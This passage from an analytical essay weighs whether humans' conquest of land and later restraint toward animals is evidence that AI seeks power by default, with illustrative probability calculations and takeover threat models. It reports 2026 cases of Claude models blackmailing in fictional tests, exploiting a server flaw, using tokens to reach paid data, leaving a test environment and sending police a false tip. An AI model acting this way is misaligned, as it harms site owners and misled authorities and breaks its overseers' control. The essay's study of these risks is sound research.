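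The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals, when both versions scored about 52%, according to a summary of the study by Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026). Brazilek and Tidmarsh first released the test as the Animal Harm Benchmark, a name Arturs Kaņepājs and colleagues had used in 2025 for a different set of questions, some of them from Reddit. They now call their test ANIMA.

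A merciful model is much weaker evidence than an independent case if it may have copied its mercy from humans. In the earlier calculation, merciful humans favoured a rate of 1 in 2 over a rate of 1 in 1,000 by 500 to 1. A second, independent merciful case would multiply those odds by 500 again. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that a model copies human mercy from its training text, and a 10% chance that it is an independent draw. The probability of a merciful model is then 0.95 at the higher rate and about 0.90 at the lower one, so a merciful model would multiply the odds by only about 1.06.

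A merciless model would be somewhat better evidence, because it would have become merciless despite being trained on human writing. On the same assumptions, it would favour the lower rate by about 2 to 1. But human writing also describes factory farms, so a model that mistreated animals might have copied that behaviour too.

The same dependence on human writing makes humans more useful for predicting these particular systems. The chance that humans and AI share an underlying rate, 20% in the earlier illustration, should be higher for AI trained on human writing than for a mind built in some other way. But such AI may copy the whole uneven record of how humans treat other species, not just the wildlife reserves, and later training may remove some of what it copied.

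Evidence of apparent power-seeking has the same problem. In earlier experiments, Claude models threatened to blackmail people in fictional scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. The company says newer models no longer behave this way. If that explanation is right, the threats came more from human stories about machines than from models learning independently that survival is useful. The training text presumably also contains predictions that AI will treat humans as humans treat chickens.

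Present AI systems also differ from humans in that they have no lasting power over people or any other species. Humans were an interesting case because they have such power. A model steering a simulated tractor makes choices about animals within a task that people set and can end, so even a fully independent model would not yet be a second dominant agent.

### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents now act on real systems, and some of their conduct is relevant to the appetite for power. In October 2026 Anthropic described cases in which Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company saw most of this as persistence, meaning that a model worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. For example, when a university's public analysis tool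 returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server, used it to run commands and completed the calculation. Another model used access tokens from a local government's website to reach data that the government charges for.

The incidents fit the idea that training on task success encourages systems to take whatever access a task seems to need. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian account of the same disclosure, compares this to reward hacking, in which a system meets the formal test of success in a way its developers did not want. It adds that Anthropic is revising its training so that models are not rewarded for getting around restrictions. Christiano worried about this kind of training pressure, since respecting other people's rules is a disadvantage when breaking them completes the task.

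Other disclosures are more mixed. In July, Anthropic said some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals, though it had seen the model misbehave to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic has also published case studies of models acting against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model.

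A model that takes extra access to finish a calculation has done something that could help it gain power, but this is very different from trying to keep control over people. The incidents also give almost no evidence about regard for the weak, because the models did not have power over anyone.

People can easily read too much into such stories. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and observers were thrilled when she signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence"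 was mostly repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers who study scheming in AI models likewise rely too much on anecdotes, omit proper comparisons and describe models as having thoughts and intentions without good evidence. In some experiments, for instance, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then counted ruthless behaviour as a sign of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they think the danger may be real.

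Claude Haiku 4.5 once sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which is a good test of this advice. A person who did that would probably be lying. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as showing that the model had been producing example content for a practice task, and warned that a model's own explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives. Whatever the motive, the action was serious because the police received a false tip.

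By these standards, the tractor experiment is better evidence than most of the incidents. It used rocks to test whether the models understood the game, and hay bales to test whether they were sparing animals or just avoiding obstacles. When its instructions mentioned morality, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided 99% of the bales as well as nearly all the animals, so its apparent mercy may have been general caution. Anthropic's October cases have no such comparisons, and a list of incidents cannot show how often models behave well in the same situations.

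## Does the human record count for or against default power-seeking?

Human history is still the best-known example of what a highly capable agent does when it can take power. That history can count for or against default power-seeking only if the claim predicts something that rival claims do not. Its predictions depend on how strong a version of the claim is meant.

### From useful to catastrophic

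Thorstad points out that power can be useful to agents that never pursue it, and that agents can pursue some power without causing a catastrophe. The strongest claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks human behaviour shows how much stronger this is than the claim that agents seek some power. Most people want to be paid, but hardly anyone tries to control the world, partly because most people find it unappealing.

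That is true of how people treat one another, but how they treat animals fits the strongest claim better. Farmers cleared so much forest for crops, and loggers cut so much for timber, that gorillas lost control of their future. None of this required anyone to want power over gorillas. Thorstad could answer that people hold back from harming one another because they value one another's welfare, and that an AI might value ours. The danger would then depend on whether it does. An AI that cared as little about us as farmers cared about forest beetles could be catastrophic without wanting to rule.

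A common defence of the strongest claim is that people will deploy misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not want, and that such AI would seek catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad objects that an AI's goals can be slightly wrong without being dangerous. An AI that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would not need to overthrow anyone. The defence works only if the AI's goals are so badly wrong that it would find disempowering humanity an acceptable way to achieve them.

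Russell imagines an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Real systems have made smaller mistakes of this kind. One agent, whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

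The model's answer is good evidence that it understood the problem, but weaker evidence of what it would do. In the tractor experiment, several models evidently understood that animals matter, but spared them only when the instructions mentioned morality.

### Counting possible goals

Informal arguments like these have not convinced sceptics, so some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states of the world and collects rewards. They define power as roughly the reward the agent can expect to collect in future, averaged over the goals it might have. They prove that states with more options tend to give more power for most goals, where "most" means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states.

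In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any of nine other states. If ten different rewards are assigned to the ten states at random, shutdown gets the highest one only a tenth of the time, so the agent does better by staying on in the other nine-tenths of cases.

Thorstad objects that an agent can avoid shutdown without trying to disempower anyone, and that an agent with more power in this sense might use it to save whales. He also thinks the result depends too much on how one counts states. He imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland had 90 states and replaced shutdown in the simplified example, the highest reward would fall there about 91% of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would then enter Dreamland and stay there, so either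 developers have an easy way to make AI harmless or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled goals reveal little about an agent whose goals come from training. Someone who helps an old lady across the street was not close to wanting to rob her, even if there were many crimes they could have committed instead.

The Dreamland objection is hard to answer because the result depends on how one describes the possibilities, as with uniform priors. The objection about training is less decisive because it assumes that training will give AI roughly decent goals, which pessimists doubt. Thorstad claims that the leading defences do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but he does not try to prove it false.

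### When power is worth seeking

Tarsney finds more truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He considers agents whose goals are random, with no bias towards particular outcomes, and who choose whatever gives the best result on average. Something is a *weakly* convergent goal if these agents are at least as likely to choose more of it as less, *strictly* convergent if they are more likely to choose more of it than less, and *absolutely* convergent if they choose more of it with probability 1.

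Power is strictly convergent when one position lets an agent do everything it could do from another, and something more. The convergence is absolute if the position also improves the agent's chances of getting *whatever* it might want, as extra money or computing power might. In that case, the agent will accept at least a small risk to reach the position.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can have either a veto, which rules out one outcome and gives the others a chance of 1/3 each, or a boost, which raises one outcome to a chance of 1/2 and gives the others 1/6 each. An agent that fears a single disaster and likes everything else will want the veto, because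 it removes the disaster. An agent that wants only one outcome will want the boost, since 1/2 is better than 1/3. Nobody can say which gives the agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

This matters much less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most of Tarsney's agents would have reason to seek such power unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world with many powerful rivals, seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life, so instrumental convergence predicts much less. Similarly, *A Framework for Thinking About AI Power Seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If that assumption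 is false, an AI deciding whether to try would face more complicated trade-offs.

Humans have faced both strong and weak resistance. Anyone who wants to rule other people has to overcome rivals, laws and armies, and most people never try. People who cleared forests faced animals that could hardly resist. Carlsmith makes a similar point in answer to the objection that humans don't seek much power. He quotes Pinker's remark that women are an advanced intelligence produced by evolution and don't behave like conquistadors. Carlsmith replies that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Human treatment of animals is therefore a better guide to an AI far stronger than all its rivals than to one among many of similar strength.

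Tarsney also points out that gaining power does not always mean taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each of them has complete power over the pizza. He expects power to be at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not give way. Humans and forest animals were in that position, because land cleared to grow maize could no longer be forest.

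### Updating on two observations

Two parts of the human record bear on default power-seeking. Humans took most of the land and resources they could use, and they later gave up some of their gains for the sake of weaker species. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the claim is true and treats humans as a fair example of a capable agent. They think the taking had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, since humans might have wanted land for reasons peculiar to humans. They give the later restraint a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. The odds become:

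1 × (0.9 / 0.4) × (0.5 / 0.7) ≈ 1.6

That is a probability of about 62%, so the record as a whole slightly favours the claim. Someone who finds restraint more surprising in a power-seeking agent might use 0.2 and 0.8 instead, which lowers the odds to about 0.56, a probability of about 36%.

These two people disagree only about the restraint. The taking alone would have moved either of them from 50% to 69%. The restraint cancels this out if it is 2.25 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true.

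The numbers are invented, and the ones for restraint must be conditional on the earlier taking, because a species that never took land has none to give back. The numbers for the taking may be too far apart because of the selection effect on evidence about dominance. If that effect made the taking certain either way, only the restraint would count as evidence, and the two people would end at about 42% and 20%.

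People interpret the restraint in four main ways. The figures below are again only illustrations, with the probability if the claim is true before the probability if it is false:

| Interpretation | Taking | Restraint | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint supports the claim | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.5 | 73% |
| Restraint counts against it | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 36% |
| Restraint is neutral | 0.9, 0.4 | Equal | 69% |
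| The whole record is beside the point | Equal | Equal | 50% |

### Power first, restraint later

Some people who expect AI to dominate humans think the restraint supports their view, because it came only after humans already dominated other species. Governments created most protected areas in the twentieth century, when people already controlled most of the land they could farm. On this view, power-seeking agents gather resources first and then spend them on whatever they like, which for humans includes conserving some animals. Protected areas also left people in charge, since a government that creates one can usually abolish it.

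*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a similar future for humans. AI might let humanity survive because this would take only a tiny share of its resources, much as humans probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no effort or resources and carried no risk. But humans would never get their power back, so an agent that spares a weaker species may still have taken power from it.

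People who count humans' late restraint toward other species as support for default power-seeking would surely have counted the killing of every large animal on Earth as support too. If the hypothesis fits both outcomes equally well, neither supports it. They need a reason to think that late restraint is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

The timing also has other explanations. Naturalists established only around 1800 that species could die out, and people could hardly try to prevent extinctions before they knew extinction was possible. Some restraint is also much older than national parks. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka issued an edict listing animals it was forbidden to kill. His subjects already dominated most of those animals, but humans as a whole were far from controlling most of the planet's land.

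### Value left untaken

The human record can also be read as evidence against default power-seeking, since a real power-seeker would not have stopped where humans did. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that as humans become more powerful, they preserve more of what is complex and undisturbed. Its examples are the environmental movement, the protection of the Nicobar islanders from outside contact and the sterilisation of Mars probes so that they don't carry life from Earth. It predicts that a superintelligence would spread through the universe but leave the Earth and its surroundings alone, except to observe and learn.

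If concern for other species reliably grew with power, that would be important evidence, because it would suggest that an agent more powerful than humans would be gentler still. But as humans have gained power, they have also become better at using animals, most obviously in factory farms. Sterilising a Mars probe costs little compared with the mission, and scientists who want to look for life there have a selfish reason to avoid contaminating the planet. Even an agent interested in complexity might not protect most people, since it could learn a great deal from a small sample.

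This restraint also counts against only some versions of the claim, such as the view that powerful agents will use every last resource. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires only that they take enough for others to lose their power permanently, and no reserve has given chimpanzees any power over humans. Someone who uses 0.2 and 0.8 for the restraint should therefore say whether they predict that AI would leave us in control, or only that it would leave us something.

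### A goal like any other

If the wish to preserve nature is just an odd human desire, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, then human restraint toward other species counts neither for nor against default power-seeking. Humans gained power and used some of it to get what they wanted, and some of them happened to want wild animals to survive. An agent with other desires might have used the same power to turn everything into paperclips.

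*Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the strong form of the thesis, that dangerous strategies would be useful for the vast majority of goals a superintelligence might have. It attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice. A superintelligence might care about ten million strange things, it argues, and happy, free humans would not be the best way to achieve any of them.

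This is consistent, but the disagreement is then about how often an agent's goals include something that makes it hold back. The human record is relevant to that question. If the only known dominant species has such a goal, that is at least weak evidence that other powerful agents might have one, for the reasons Christiano gave about kindness. Even a tiny preference could be enough if sparing humans takes as few resources as he suggested in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*.

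Yudkowsky and Soares can reply with their claim that an AI's preferences would be stranger than ours. That may be true, but their evidence for it is about how developers make AI. The claim is a reason to doubt that humans are a good guide to AI, and that doubt applies to human greed as much as to human restraint. Someone who accepts it should also move the two probabilities assigned to the taking, 0.9 and 0.4, closer together.

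### Power is useful to anyone with a goal

Carlsmith's answer to the objection about evolved ambition also suggests that all of the human record is irrelevant. His argument starts from the usefulness of power rather than from human behavior, so it could be sound even if humans had been gentle. On this view, each of the two observations is equally likely whether or not AI seeks power by default, so the human record doesn't change the odds.

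Carlsmith's version of the claim is also narrower than a claim about intelligence in general, because it covers only AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans based on a model of the world, and understands what it would gain from having power over people. Suppose developers want such an AI to send electricity to two towns, but during certain storms it plans to supply only one. Its objectives are already wrong, and while planning it could work out that access to more computers would help. He thinks we should then expect it to seek that access, unless its objectives or its habits of planning rule this out.

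Carlsmith accepts that the AI in charge of the grid might never consider seizing power, perhaps because training had discouraged such plans. Similarly, people rarely consider murder when they plan their week. But he suspects this would be hard to arrange, because the AI would have to keep overlooking an option that it understood and that would serve its aims. Murder hardly ever serves most people's aims, so they lose little by ignoring it.

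For this reason, Carlsmith describes instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about many advanced AI systems rather than a truth about the concept of planning. That makes humans harder to dismiss as irrelevant. If the question is whether agents that understand the value of power usually pursue it, humans are the clearest observed examples. Someone could still argue that AI will be too different from humans for the comparison to help, but the logic of instrumental convergence cannot settle how similar the two are.

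A middle position is to give the human record a little weight. If we use the earlier illustrative 20% chance that humans and artificial agents are alike in the relevant way, the 62% probability falls to about 52% and the 36% probability rises to about 47%. The two people who disagreed sharply about human restraint then differ by only five percentage points on AI.

But it would be inconsistent to use the human case only when it is frightening. Someone who cites the gorillas as evidence that AI will take power cannot dismiss wildlife reserves on the grounds that the argument was never about humans. Carlsmith mostly avoids this inconsistency because he puts much less weight on the comparison with other species than on the usefulness of power.

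### Do more intelligent species usually displace others?

Under three of the four interpretations, the human conquest of land is some evidence for default power-seeking. People who make that inference sometimes assume that more intelligent species generally displace less intelligent ones. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects conflict whenever two species both want to be the dominant one on the planet. AI Impacts quotes him on this in its account of the second species argument.

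In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues deny that more intelligent species, as a rule, drive less intelligent ones to extinction. They know of no species other than humans that has done so, and they note that much less intelligent organisms have done enormous damage. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction that removed about three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues also reject the picture of species in a hierarchy with a winner at the top, because species depend on one another in complicated ways and natural selection often favours cooperation between them.

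They then list three ways one species can wipe out another: competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to current AI, because people supply its electricity, chips and raw materials. In their view, a superintelligence would presumably know this and want to keep humans alive, because it would need them much as humans need plants for oxygen.

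Richards and colleagues are right that intelligence is a poor predictor of which species cause extinctions, and the damage done by introduced rats and cats is further evidence. But default power-seeking does not require that more intelligent species generally cause more extinctions. If only humans have crossed the threshold at which planning and shared knowledge bring control, the history of plants cannot show what another agent above that threshold would do. Plants are not very reassuring either, because they destroyed other species without competing for dominance or wanting anything, which is roughly how people worried about an indifferent AI expect it to harm us.

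AI's dependence on people is a better reason for hope, but it may not last. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence might decide humans were unnecessary if machines could run the mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping alone. They expect such an economy to take a long time to build, with many chances for people to intervene. Those chances would help only if people recognised them and were willing to stop automating, and companies would have strong financial reasons to continue.

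### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference

Some people think that even a misaligned AI would probably not destroy or enslave humanity, because relations between agents with different aims usually turn out less badly. One common outcome is mutualism, in which both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander close to their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and find rodents more easily among the herd. Another common outcome is avoiding conflict. Jellyfish sting people, but swimming somewhere else is much easier than exterminating jellyfish. The most common outcome is indifference, which is how people treat most plankton.

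On this view, a more capable AI is not necessarily more likely to cause a catastrophe. An AI that found it easier to destroy us would also find it easier to work with us or stay out of our way.

However, greater ability does not make all of these options easier to the same extent. *IMO, the best argument for AI safety looks something like this* quotes Jeremiah England, who observes that there seem to be two main reasons to treat someone well if you don't care about them: they perform better for you, or they will "raise hell" if you don't. The first reason applies to the wolves, which are gentle with young geladas partly because they still need help to catch rodents. A much more capable AI could remove both reasons by building machines that outperform human workers and by making human resistance hopeless. The essay predicts that a conflict after an AI takeover would resemble European conquests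 in Africa and the Americas at best, and human conflicts with wild animals at worst.

Counting all relations between species also makes catastrophe look rarer than it is for species whose land or resources another species wants. Suppose people share a region with 10,000 species, 500 of them on land people want to farm. If half of those 500 die out and the rest survive, the region loses only 2.5% of its species, but a species on the farmland had a 50% chance of extinction. Humans would probably be more like the 500, since an AI would start out using the same land, electricity and metals that we use.

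A stronger party's indifference is safe only for those who have nothing it wants. People have mostly ignored deep-sea worms, and the worms have mostly been unharmed. People also ignored many of the beetles in the forests they cleared, and nobody knows how many of those beetle species are now extinct.
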